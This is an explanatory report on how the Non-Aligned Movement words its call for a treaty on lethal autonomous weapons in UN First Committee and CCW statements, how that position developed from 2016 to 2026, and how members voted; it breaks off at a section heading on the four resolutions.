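# Non-Aligned Movement statements on lethal autonomous weapons in the UN First Committee

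## The Movement, the First Committee and how a group statement is made

The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) is a group of 121 states, most of them developing countries, that agree on common positions and speak as a bloc at the United Nations. Each October it addresses the First Committee, where all 193 members of the UN General Assembly discuss disarmament and international security. The Movement speaks mostly about nuclear weapons there. Its statements also include a passage on lethal autonomous weapons, in which it calls for a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or treaty protocol that binds the states that join it.

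Lethal autonomous weapons (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They reached the UN agenda in 2013. That spring Christof Heyns, the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked governments not to make or use them until states had agreed on rules. In November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through protocols, decided to hold a first meeting on the subject. States then disagreed for years about what the term covered. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries agreed on a text defining it in September 2026, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The text is not legally binding.

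### Members, observers and consensus

Governments that wanted to stay out of both the American and the Soviet camp held the Movement's first summit in Belgrade in September 1961, largely on the initiative of the Yugoslav president, Josip Broz Tito. The founders excluded members of multilateral military alliances formed in the context of great-power conflicts. Governments with little in common can still belong. *Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, lists Singapore, North Korea, Chile, Iran, India and Pakistan as members.

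Counts of the membership vary slightly. NTI lists 121 members and 18 observer states, while India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Members and other Participants of NAM Movement* lists 120 and 17. The ministry's figures predate Russia becoming an observer in 2021 and South Sudan joining in January 2024. RRI's *Indonesia Reaffirms Commitment to Nuclear Disarmament at the 2026 NPT* (2026), a report by Indonesia's state radio, gives a third figure of 118 members. The report concerns a conference on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which some members of the Movement, including India and Pakistan, have never joined.

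China, Russia and Brazil are observers. They may attend the Movement's meetings but are not members, and the Movement does not speak for them in its statements. Lex International, a Geneva philanthropic group that AFP quoted in September 2026, counted Brazil among the leaders of the push for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons and Russia among the main opponents, but because both are only observers, their conduct is not evidence about the Movement. The State of Palestine is a full member and a party to the CCW, but it is not a UN member state and has no vote in the First Committee, so at most 120 of the Movement's 121 members can vote there.

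The Movement has no constitution and no permanent secretariat. Its highest body is a summit of heads of state, held roughly every three years. The country that takes the chair at a summit does the administrative work until the next one, through its foreign ministry and its mission in New York. Uganda took the chair at the Kampala summit in January 2024. Between summits, foreign ministers meet to review progress and take up new issues, as they did in October 2025, when they issued the Movement's *Kampala Declaration* (2025). Ambassadors in New York coordinate day to day in a Coordinating Bureau, and a working group handles disarmament.

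All these bodies decide by consensus, which NTI describes as meaning substantial agreement but not unanimity in the Movement's practice. A government that dislikes a passage in a summit or ministerial document can let the document through and enter a reservation. Disagreement is harder to see in First Committee statements. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Uganda* (2025), the group's main text of that session, lists no reservations and does not show which members wanted a paragraph and which merely accepted it.

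India is the obvious example of a member at odds with the group's statement. It belongs to both the Movement and the CCW, so it is one of the states that, according to the 2025 statement, have agreed on the urgent need for a binding instrument. Yet Lex International put India on the same list of opponents as Russia. That sentence could hardly have stayed in the statement under a unanimity rule, but the Movement's rule allows it to remain for years while a large member works against it elsewhere.

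### The First Committee's session

The committee works in three phases. In 2025, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025), it held a general debate on the whole field from 8 to 17 October and thematic discussions, one group of subjects at a time, from 17 to 28 October, then acted on draft resolutions and decisions from 30 October to 6 November. The 2026 programme kept the same order. Delegations discuss autonomous weapons in the general debate and again in the thematic debate on conventional weapons, which covers weapons other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones.

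Groups make statements in the first two phases, and in the third each state votes for itself. The procedure does not require a government to vote in line with a statement that another country delivered on its behalf three weeks earlier, and the roll calls show members of the Movement voting differently from one another.

The committee adopts recommendations. In 2025 it sent 60 draft resolutions and four draft decisions to the General Assembly, where the same states act on them again, usually in December. The resulting resolutions do not bind states as a treaty does. They can record a majority view, request a report from the Secretary-General or set up consultations. Earlier resolutions on autonomous weapons led to both a report and a round of informal talks in New York in 2025. The Assembly can also convene a treaty conference. It decided to do so in December 2016, and the conference produced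 the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons the next year, which binds only the states that have joined it.

The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons is much less ambitious. In the first of its four operative paragraphs, the Assembly underlines that the subject needs a comprehensive and inclusive approach, and in the second it stresses the urgency of dealing with it in the context of the CCW. In the third it calls upon the CCW's parties to work towards completing a set of elements for an instrument, "with a view to future negotiations". Only the fourth begins with "Decides", and there the Assembly puts the item on its agenda for 2026. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international alliance of campaign groups, called this a modest approach and was disappointed that the Assembly had not acted on what the alliance sees as a majority's wish to start negotiations.

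The Movement did not submit that text. It presents its own resolutions every year, seven in 2025, and Indonesia submits them on the group's behalf, as it did with the Movement's *Convening of the 4th special session of the General Assembly* (2025). Their subjects include multilateralism, the link between disarmament and development, and the Indian Ocean as a zone of peace, but none is about autonomous weapons. The Movement therefore sets out its position on these weapons in statements and documents, and its members vote on this subject only when other states have written the drafts.

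### Who speaks, and from which text

Two countries spoke for the Movement in 2025. Uganda, the chair, delivered its general debate statement on 8 October. Indonesia delivered its statement on conventional weapons on 23 October.

The division of labour has shifted over time. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2018* (2018) records that Indonesia also gave the Movement's general debate statement that year, although Venezuela held the chair. Indonesia coordinates the Movement's disarmament work and continued to do so as the chair passed from Venezuela to Azerbaijan to Uganda. It also speaks in its national capacity. In *Statement by H.E. Hari Prabowo* (2025), its chargé d'affaires addressed the general debate two days after Uganda and aligned Indonesia with the Movement's statement before giving national views. A quotation from "Indonesia" may therefore be the position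 of one government or of 121, and only the opening lines of the speech show which.

In the conventional weapons debate, the African Group, the Arab Group and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) spoke directly after Indonesia delivered the Movement's statement, and each began by supporting it or aligning itself with it. Since most of their members already belong to the Movement, these endorsements add little to the number of states behind the statement.

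Every group statement exists in two forms, a full written text and a shorter speech, because delegates have only a few minutes at the microphone and write far more than they can read out. Uganda's general debate text, headed "FULL VERSION", runs to 73 paragraphs over 17 pages and would take most of an hour to read aloud. Indonesia's speech of 23 October lasted just under four minutes, by the time stamps in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 14th plenary meeting* (2025), and ended with a promise to upload the full statement. At the same meeting, Algeria's microphone was cut off after about three minutes, in the middle of its concluding sentence.

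The practice is well established. The Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2022), on nuclear weapons, was already labelled "FULL". The written version is the better guide to what the group has agreed. The Movement's *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), from that year's NPT conference, has "Adopted" above "FULL VERSION", which suggests that members approve the long text and the speaker then cuts it to fit the time.

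Because a delegate may read out only an extract of the group's statement, a phrase missing from the speech is weak evidence that the group has dropped it. Uganda's full text of 8 October refers to an "urgent need" for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. On 23 October Indonesia spoke more loosely of a need for new legally binding provisions, but its speech was an extract, and the long version may well contain the "urgent need" sentence. Indonesia also mentioned international human rights law in connection with these weapons, which Uganda's paragraph on them does not. A phrase that a delegate did speak is good evidence that the group accepts it. To show that the group has dropped a phrase, a reader needs two full texts from the same debate in different years.

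The UN's automatic transcript of the 23 October meeting can also mislead readers. It is not an official record, and in the passage on the CCW it twice gives "NAM States parties" as "Non state parties". Read literally, that attributes the position to the states that have not joined the treaty.

Some within the Movement criticise the length of its texts. RRI's *Indonesia Urges Internal Reform of NAM to Strengthen Global Solidarity* (2025) reported that Indonesia's deputy foreign minister, Arrmanatha Nasir, urged members at the Kampala ministerial meeting to break the habit of producing "thousands of pages of documents". Consensus drafting probably adds to the length, because keeping an agreed paragraph is easier than reopening it.

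### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. Its chair keeps a "rolling text", an evolving draft of elements for an instrument. The treaty has 128 parties, while the First Committee has 193 member states.

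The CCW's parties also decide by consensus, but they apply it more strictly than the Movement does, and a single objection blocks a decision. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for that year's First Committee resolution (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The vote did not bind the CCW's parties, who met in Geneva three weeks later to settle what the expert group should do next. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. At the end it rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which leaves the instrument's legal status open (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The talks now continue until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

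Several of the Movement's most prominent members are not parties to this treaty. Indonesia, Iran and North Korea have not joined it, and Egypt signed in 1981 but has not ratified it. States outside the treaty can follow the Geneva meetings as observers, but they have no part in the consensus and so cannot block a decision. India, Pakistan, Cuba and South Africa are parties, so any one of them could block a decision.

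The Movement's statements use "NAM" for positions that all members share and "NAM States Parties" for positions on a treaty that some members have not joined. The 2025 statement uses the second form for the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties and for the CCW.

The grammatical subject changes more than once in the paragraph on autonomous weapons. The Movement as a whole holds that these weapons raise ethical, legal, humanitarian and security questions that states should examine thoroughly, and it urges states to make progress on the rolling text. But it is the "NAM States Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons" who have agreed on the urgent need for a legally binding instrument. Read literally, that wording does not cover Iran, Egypt or North Korea. It also does not cover Indonesia, which spoke for those parties on 23 October but is not one of them.

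## The call for a legally binding instrument, session by session

The sentence about an "urgent need" was added to an older paragraph. In their documents of 2016 and April 2018, the Movement's leaders and ministers asked only that states discuss autonomous weapons. The Movement was already calling for a treaty at the expert talks in Geneva in March 2018, but it added the demand to its summit and ministerial documents later, probably in 2019.

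### From discussion to a treaty

The Movement's New York statements are based on texts its leaders and ministers have already approved. Indonesia's ambassador, Percaya (2013), began the October 2013 general debate statement by reiterating the positions in the Movement's summit and ministerial documents, so readers can look in those documents for the origin of a phrase.

The Non-Aligned Movement's *Margarita Declaration*, adopted at a summit in Venezuela in September 2016, included a paragraph on autonomous weapons. In it, heads of state said that these weapons raise ethical, legal, moral, technical and security questions, which states should examine in the light of international law, but they did not ask for a treaty. The CCW parties among them welcomed the informal expert meetings held in Geneva in 2014, 2015 and 2016, and supported more deliberations there "on the basis of an agreed mandate".

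Indonesia used the same language in the First Committee within weeks. On 12 October 2016, Stop Killer Robots argued for a pre-emptive ban in its *Statement to the UN General Assembly First Committee* and noted that Indonesia, on the Movement's behalf, had appealed to states to have the questions "thoroughly deliberated and examined". Indonesia had therefore raised the subject for the Movement by that date, and may have done so a year or two earlier, since the Geneva meetings began in 2014.

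Ministers meeting in Baku in April 2018 repeated the paragraph word for word in the Non-Aligned Movement's *Baku Final Document* (2018). They still welcomed the informal meetings of 2014 to 2016 and did not mention the expert group that had since replaced them. Again they did not call for a treaty, although the Movement had called for one in Geneva the month before, in a working paper that Venezuela submitted to the expert group.

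The call therefore entered the leaders' and ministers' documents after April 2018, most likely at the October 2019 summit, also in Baku. The evidence for that summit is indirect. In the New York statements, the sentence begins by citing the expert group's 2019 report. Venezuela's ambassador in Geneva, Constant Rosales (2022), also included the call in his statement and named the summit's final document as the source of the position he was presenting. Drafters could still have added the sentence somewhat later.

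The sentence had appeared in the First Committee by 20 October 2022, when Indonesia's delegate told the conventional weapons debate that the Movement's CCW parties had agreed on "an urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument", according to the official record (United Nations, *First Committee 16th meeting*, 2022).

The Kampala summit of January 2024 seems to have changed little. Uganda hosted it, but when Uganda spoke for the group at the CCW that November, it traced the position to a ministerial meeting held in Baku in July 2023. It cited only one Kampala text, a declaration on Palestine (Non-Aligned Movement, 2024). The drafters had clearly reused an older statement, because the heading still refers to the "2023 Meeting" of the CCW's parties and the last page carries the address of Azerbaijan's mission. The Non-Aligned Movement's Kampala Declaration came from a later ministerial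 meeting, held on 15 and 16 October 2025. Uganda had given its general debate statement a week before that meeting, so the declaration cannot be the source of the statement's wording.

### The paragraph clause by clause

Kwoba (2025), Uganda's deputy permanent representative, delivered the fullest recent New York version on 8 October 2025. It starts with the list of questions. Both of the Movement's speeches that month added "humanitarian" to the list and changed the earlier "technical" to "technological". The Movement does not answer the questions. It says that states should examine whether and how the weapons conform to international law, but not that the weapons are immoral or unlawful, so a government that opposes a treaty can accept this position.

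Uganda also said that the examination should happen "inter alia at the United Nations", a phrase missing from the 2016, 2018 and 2022 versions. The phrase leaves some room for talks in New York, but the Movement did not propose a UN negotiation, and the rest of the paragraph concerns the CCW.

Uganda referred to international law "including international humanitarian law", the law of armed conflict, but not to international human rights law, which appears in the summit and ministerial texts of 2016 and 2018, the 2022 speech in New York and both Geneva statements. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, while human rights law also governs how police and border guards use weapons. The omission was probably a matter of drafting, since Indonesia named both bodies of law 15 days later.

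In the call itself, which comes next, the Movement's CCW parties "take note" of the expert group's 2019 consensus report "and have agreed" on the urgent need for a binding instrument. The parties that agreed are the Movement's own. The expert group, which includes Russia and the United States, has never agreed on this, though the sentence could be misread to mean that it did in 2019. In UN usage, "taking note" of a report means neither approving nor disapproving of it.

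The parties also use a weak verb, saying they want to "pursue" an instrument. In the same speech, Uganda spoke of an urgent need for the "conclusion" of a treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons from nuclear attack, and specified that it must be universal, unconditional, non-discriminatory and irrevocable. On nuclear disarmament, the Movement demanded "timebound" steps. By contrast, Uganda did not define autonomous weapons, list what a treaty on them should prohibit or set a date, and asked only for progress "at the earliest". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had by then been urging states to agree on binding rules by 2026, but neither of the Movement's October 2025 speeches adopted that date.

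| Text | Bodies of law named | Call for a treaty | What the Movement asked of the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, September 2016 | Humanitarian and human rights law | None | Continue on an agreed mandate |
| Ministerial meeting, April 2018 | Humanitarian and human rights law | None | Continue on an agreed mandate |
| Conventional weapons debate, October 2022 | Humanitarian and human rights law | "Urgent need" | No specific request |
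| CCW meeting, November 2022 | Humanitarian and human rights law | "Urgent need", with prohibitions and regulations | A new mandate focused on a binding instrument |
| CCW meeting, November 2024 | Humanitarian and human rights law | "Urgent need", with prohibitions and regulations | Fulfil the 2023 mandate, then strengthen it |
| General debate, 8 October 2025 | Humanitarian law | "Urgent need" | Progress on the rolling text |
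| Conventional weapons debate, 23 October 2025 (as spoken) | Humanitarian and human rights law | "Need for new legally binding provisions" | Progress on elements of an instrument |

UN Transcripts records the phrase "new legally binding provisions" for 23 October 2025. The Movement's CCW parties had already used it in Geneva in 2022 and 2024, in statements that also contain the "urgent need" sentence. The phrase sounds weaker than the 2022 speech, but Indonesia seems to have borrowed it from the Geneva text, and the group had not settled on a weaker demand.

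The material around the call changed between 2022 and 2025. In 2022 Indonesia told the First Committee that the parties wanted a treaty and took note of two reports. By 2025 both speakers also urged progress on the expert group's current work, which may or may not lead to a treaty. Uganda welcomed the group's 2023 conclusion that states need to keep control over these weapons to comply with international law. A government can support these additions without wanting new binding rules.

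### The case made in Geneva

In New York the Movement hardly explains why a treaty is necessary. It gives its reasons in longer statements to the CCW's annual meetings, on behalf of its members that are parties to the convention and unnamed "other States Parties". Its November 2022 and November 2024 statements make almost the same case.

The Movement begins by calling the rapid development and possible use of lethal autonomous weapons "alarming and worrying". It wants the CCW to act urgently on a "precautionary approach", meaning that states should make rules before they know how much harm the weapons will do.

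The Movement also wants the expert group to consider who is responsible when an autonomous weapon causes an unlawful act, distinguishing the responsibility of states from the accountability of the people who develop, deploy and use the weapon. It raises ethical objections to leaving the use of force to machines. It also says that discussion of the weapons' "critical functions", a term that usually means selecting and attacking targets, must lead to regulations ensuring "meaningful human control". That phrase, which does not appear in the New York texts, is the closest the Movement comes to saying what a treaty should require, but the Movement does not say how much control is enough.

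The Movement also cites security as a reason for a legally binding instrument, pointing to the risk of an arms race in fully autonomous weapons and their effect on regional and international peace. It also wants common definitions, including one for semi-autonomous weapons.

The treaty the Movement describes would be an instrument under the CCW containing both "prohibitions and regulations", so some autonomous weapons would remain legal under conditions. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach, and it has support well outside the Movement. The European Union endorsed it in the First Committee on 23 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023). The Movement also notes in Geneva that the CCW exists to balance humanitarian concerns against the legitimate military usefulness of weapons.

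The Movement lists lighter measures that other governments have proposed: a political declaration, a code of conduct, national weapons reviews (a government's own legal check on a new weapon), confidence-building measures and a committee of experts. It says that none of these can substitute for a treaty, but does not argue the point at length. In the same statements, it complains that states fail to honour even their binding commitments on conventional weapons. This could support its position, since states would presumably honour voluntary promises even less, but it also means that a treaty alone would not guarantee good conduct.

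### The reply that existing law is enough

Russia told the First Committee on 1 November 2023 that international humanitarian law "fully applies" to lethal autonomous weapons and does not need updating for them, according to the official UN record, *A/C.1/78/PV.28*. It therefore opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons. It also objected to the General Assembly taking up the subject at all, arguing that this would weaken the expert group and divide states.

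Both sides accept that existing law applies. The Movement's CCW parties say that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems", including autonomous ones. An attacker using any weapon must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions. If a machine cannot be used within those rules, using it is already illegal, and a treaty that only repeated them would add little.

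The dispute is over questions the rules leave unsettled: how well a commander must understand a system before activating it, how long it may run unsupervised, and whether someone must be able to stop it. The expert group's 2023 conclusion that control is needed to uphold the law helps the Movement, because the group works by consensus and Russia did not block the conclusion. But the conclusion does not establish that a new treaty is needed, and Russia can answer that each state can ensure control through its own procedures.

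The Movement would have a stronger legal case if these statements named particular weapons or uses that current law permits and a treaty should forbid. Its ethical argument does not depend on such a gap, because it would justify limits even on a machine that followed humanitarian law perfectly. A speaker at the 2023 meeting said that an algorithm might be able to determine what is legal but could never determine what is ethical, according to the United Nations press release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Egypt, a member of the Movement, said that algorithms must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

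### What the CCW talks have produced

In November 2022 the Movement's parties told the CCW that the expert group's new mandate "must focus on a legally binding instrument", but they did not get this. A year later the CCW's parties extended the group's work to 2026 and told it to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", as the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* reports. The mandate included the words "without prejudging its nature", so the elements could end up in a treaty or a political declaration.

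In November 2024 the Movement quoted the mandate, including those words, and said it was ready to help fulfil it. It no longer said what the mandate must contain, but asked that the group take its concerns into account "while focusing on a legally binding instrument". It still expected a stronger mandate later.

Progress was slow at first. When the experts met in Geneva in August 2024, they spent much of their debate on terminology, especially how to characterise an autonomous weapon. By October 2025 the talks centred on the chair's rolling text. The Netherlands, which held the chair, told the First Committee that two thirds of the mandate had elapsed and two formal sessions remained. Switzerland said the text already largely fulfilled the mandate and could serve as a basis for negotiations.

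Delegations still disagreed about what the text should lead to. South Africa, a member of the Movement, described the mandate as one to formulate elements "that will serve as a basis for the commencement of negotiations" on a binding instrument. The Movement's parties had wanted this in 2022, but the mandate does not say it. The United States praised the same sessions for bringing states closer to consensus on difficult concepts, and spoke of "shared understandings" on responsible use. The Movement's request for progress on the rolling text is consistent with both positions.

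The mandate ran out at the CCW's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Before the conference opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states begin negotiating rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Only Panama is a member of the Movement. Much of the pressure for a treaty at the conference therefore came from outside the Movement.

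The proposal failed, and the parties settled for the mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that one could view it positively or negatively. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

The parties' task has moved from formulating elements of an instrument to elaborating the instrument itself, which is closer to what the Movement has been asking for. But they still have not agreed that it will be legally binding.

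## Unequal technology, the spread of weapons and access to AI

In the Movement's New York statements, the paragraph on autonomous weapons lists ethical, legal and security questions and calls for a treaty. It does not present the weapons as a problem of inequality, and neither the October 2022 nor the October 2025 version mentions a technology gap or the spread of the weapons to new owners. The Movement complains about inequality in separate sentences nearby, which a reader can easily take for part of the same argument.

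The Movement's statements came closest to linking autonomous weapons with unequal technology in 2022. Right after the passage on autonomous weapons, Indonesia's delegate spoke of a "significant imbalance" between industrialized and non-aligned countries in the production, possession and trade of conventional weapons, and called on the industrialized states to reduce all three, according to the United Nations record. That complaint applies to tanks and artillery as much as to autonomous weapons. It also follows the passage on autonomous weapons in the Movement's Geneva statements, but there the speaker says "Mr. Chairman" again between the two, which usually signals a change of subject.

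In Uganda's general debate text of October 2025, the Non-Aligned Movement objected that governments spend money on "the non-peaceful application of emerging technologies" that they could spend on development. The text omits the older complaint about imbalance, which Uganda had repeated to the CCW's parties in November 2024, but this does not necessarily mean that the group has dropped it.

| Text | Imbalance in conventional arms | Right to acquire arms | Technology gap, in connection with autonomous weapons | Access to AI for peaceful purposes |
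|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional weapons debate, October 2022 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Working paper for the expert group, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No |
| CCW meeting, November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| CCW meeting, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| General debate, October 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### The security argument in Geneva

*Norm-making and the Global South* (Bode, 2019) reports that the Movement made its first joint statement on autonomous weapons to the expert group in Geneva in November 2017. The Movement urged states to move towards a negotiating mandate and a preventive ban, partly on the grounds that the weapons could lower the threshold for using force. The usual reasoning is that a government faces less political opposition to an attack if it does not risk its own soldiers. States that lack the technology have most to fear from this, because only their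 opponents would have that advantage. The same reasoning applies to missiles and remotely piloted drones, which also keep soldiers out of danger.

In 2018 the Movement submitted a working paper, "General principles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", to the expert group. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) quoted its call for an instrument "stipulating prohibitions and regulations", so by then the Movement was calling for more than a simple ban. Bode describes the Movement's joint statements of April and August that year as similar in character to its 2017 statement. In April the Movement also suggested that states adopt national moratoriums on developing the weapons, according to Pytlak (2018), in *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*.

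The Non-Aligned Movement's *Working paper* (2022) raises the question of inequality but does not mention the moratorium. It lists seven matters that a new mandate for the expert group should cover, one of which combines the risk of an arms race in fully autonomous weapons with the "technology gap amongst States". The Movement did not explain how the two are related. Presumably it expects states that fall behind to buy or build such weapons, and their rivals to respond. According to Hoppenbrouwers (2024), in *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls*, this pressure already affects middle-sized states near conflict areas, which tend to be less critical of autonomous weapons because they are interested in acquiring them.

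### Armed groups

The Movement's 2022 working paper and its CCW statements of 2022 and 2024 do not mention armed groups. In the 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons, however, states expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and proliferation "including to non-State actors", according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023). Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, also warns that the weapons could reach actors with little regard for international law.

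In paragraph 52 of its 2025 general debate statement, the Movement asked all states, and major producers in particular, to supply small arms and light weapons only to governments or to bodies that governments have authorised. The African Group said in 2022 that this matters to its members because most of the illicit small arms in Africa come from outside the continent, and illegal armed groups acquire them there.

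The Movement could extend the same rule to autonomous weapons, but it has not done so in these texts. The rule would also be less effective for these weapons, because an armed group cannot easily make a modern rifle but may be able to assemble a crude autonomous weapon from a commercial drone, an explosive and software. A treaty could bar governments from supplying finished weapons to such groups and still leave the parts on open sale.

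*Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, a 2018 paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, said governments had been "painfully slow" to address the acquisition of such weapons by non-state actors. The Movement would probably object if a small group of states settled the matter among themselves. It has said that the General Assembly should address the acquisition of weapons of mass destruction by non-state actors, taking all members' views into account, and has criticised the Security Council for legislating on the matter.

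### The right to arms and access to AI

Alongside its disarmament positions, the Movement makes two demands for access. The older one concerns weapons. In paragraph 51 of the 2025 statement, the Movement affirmed the sovereign right of states "to acquire, manufacture, export, import and retain conventional arms" for self-defence and security. It also objected to "unilateral coercive measures", its usual term for sanctions imposed without the UN's authority, and said that there should be no "undue restriction" on arms transfers, without saying what would make a restriction undue.

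The newer demand, in paragraph 66, concerns artificial intelligence. The Movement wants all states to take part on an equal footing in dealing with military AI, through a "holistic, transparent, inclusive and non-discriminatory framework" within the UN. It says measures in this area should not undermine equitable access to AI or the "inalienable right" of states to benefit from it for peaceful purposes and sustainable development. It also asks for capacity building, technical assistance and the transfer of technology, equipment and knowledge.

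Most of this wording comes from the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Representative of the Republic of Indonesia* (2025), delivered six months earlier, in April, to the UN Disarmament Commission, where all UN members discuss disarmament but do not negotiate treaties. In April the Movement also wanted the framework to be "consensus-based", but Uganda's October text leaves that word out. Without it, the framework could in principle rest on majority votes, although the omission may be only an edit.

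The phrase "inalienable right" comes from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them but kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Pytlak noticed the resemblance in April 2018, when several states at the expert talks insisted that rules on autonomous weapons should not curtail civilian uses of AI. The comparison is limited because uranium is scarce and inspectors can measure and track it, whereas anyone can copy software. There is also no AI treaty yet in which states have given up anything in return for access.

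Paragraph 66 does not formally qualify the preceding paragraph's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Movement wants talks on these weapons under the CCW and separate talks on military AI among all UN members, although the two subjects involve much of the same technology. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions.

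### One component under three kinds of rules

Suppose a company sells a drone camera with software that finds and classifies objects in the video. A rescue service can use it to look for flood survivors, and an army can fit it to an armed drone to mark possible targets for an operator. With a further change to the software, the drone could attack those targets without waiting for the operator.

The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and other technology joined into one working system that can find, choose and attack a target, so a camera on its own is not an autonomous weapon. In its 2022 working paper, the Movement said that all weapons must remain "under the direct control and supervision of humans at all times", a stricter standard than the "meaningful human control" of its speeches. The stricter standard would rule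 out a drone that attacks by itself but probably not one that waits for an operator.

A treaty banning self-directed armed drones for every state would narrow the military gap, because states that have built them would have to give them up, while the others would lose only the option of acquiring them. Rescue services could still buy drone cameras. The gap would narrow only if the leading military powers joined, and it could widen if the parties were mostly states without such weapons.

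A treaty could also preserve the technological gap between states. According to Pytlak, Russia wanted in 2018 to exclude existing weapons with a high degree of autonomy. Such an exemption would let states that already have these weapons keep them and stop others from catching up. The national moratoriums that the Movement suggested the same year carry a similar risk, because a state that stops development keeps its existing lead. Even a treaty that permits some autonomous weapons only if they are thoroughly tested would favour governments that can afford the tests.

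If governments try to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons by controlling sales of drone cameras, civilian users have less access to the cameras. Governments would have a reason to do this, because a buyer can turn a legal drone into an illegal one by changing its software after delivery. Zafonte (2018), in *Weaponized Artificial Intelligence & Stagnation in the CCW*, quotes a UN research institute's warning that reconnaissance and surveillance technology "could be rapidly weaponized". An exporter that cannot check how a buyer will use a camera may refuse to sell it, even to a rescue service.

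*The LLM Mirage* (2026) similarly criticizes existing controls on computing power as "enforced technological underdevelopment" for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. It argues that the controls also miss the narrower surveillance and weapons systems that people in those countries already face. A target-recognition camera needs far less computing power than a large language model, so the controls would probably miss it too.

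### Whether the demands fit together

In Geneva, the Non-Aligned Movement (2022) called it a paradox that leading producers of advanced weapons try to restrict the small arms that other states buy for self-defence, and Uganda repeated the passage two years later. The Movement rejected "such double standards" and wanted states to give the highest priority to controlling "the most sophisticated and destructive conventional weapons". On this view, supporting a ban on autonomous weapons is consistent with defending a right to buy rifles, because arms control should begin with the strongest states' weapons.

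The Movement justified that priority by saying that sophisticated weapons cause the largest number of innocent victims in modern wars, but it gave no figures. Outside war, small arms can matter more. The Caribbean Community, which aligned itself with the Movement's statement in October 2022, told the same meeting that illegal firearms accounted for more than 70 per cent of homicides in its region.

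The demands are compatible if a treaty bans particular weapons for all its parties but does not restrict components. The Movement took a similar approach to 3D-printed guns in 2025, when it expressed concern about people using the technology to make small arms illicitly and added that efforts to stop this should not hinder the technology's legitimate use or transfer. But any autonomous weapons that the treaty permitted would be conventional arms, which the Movement says every state has a right to acquire and trade without undue restriction. The Movement would then be defending a trade that contributes to the arms race it fears. Strict limits on transfers would solve this problem, but the Movement has not proposed any for autonomous weapons.

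Scholars disagree about how much this is a contest between rich and poor countries. Zafonte divides states into mainly northern "Developers" of the technology and mainly southern "Observers", and argues that the gap also affects who writes the definitions. A 2017 UN primer that Zafonte cites included working definitions from the Netherlands, France, Switzerland, the United States and the United Kingdom, but none from the Global South. Definitions determine which weapons a treaty covers, so a treaty may suit the states that helped write them better than those that did not.

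Hoppenbrouwers finds that a country's geopolitical situation explains its position better than membership of the Global South does. A Philippine diplomat told Hoppenbrouwers that the Movement "has not been very active" in the expert group because its members differ. At the group's 2024 session, only one working paper mentioned the digital divide, and six of the ten states behind the paper were from the Global North. This weakens the idea that inequality drives the Movement's call for a treaty, since a group mainly concerned with inequality would probably have pressed the point harder.

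Bode describes developing states as makers of international norms, whereas earlier scholars had mostly treated them as recipients. Of the 74 CCW parties that contributed formally to the talks between 2014 and 2019, 39 were from the Global South. That was just over half of the 72 Global South parties to the treaty at the time, compared with about two thirds of the other parties. *Strained missions*, a study based on interviews with diplomats, describes small states' missions trying to follow the talks with little expertise and few resources.

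In the preamble to its 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly stressed the importance of international cooperation and capacity building to close the digital divide and help developing countries take part in the discussions. The Assembly treated the divide as an obstacle to joining the talks, whereas the Movement, in Geneva, wants the technology gap on the agenda of the talks.

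## How members voted and where they part from the group

The General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, and most of the Movement's members have voted in favour each time. None of the four resolutions opens treaty negotiations, so a vote in favour is only indirect evidence that a government wants a treaty. In November 2023 the United States voted in favour but said at the same meeting that the time was not right to start negotiating a binding instrument. China abstained but said it would support a ban on fully autonomous weapons once conditions were right. Both explanations are in the official record, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023).

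### The four resolutions

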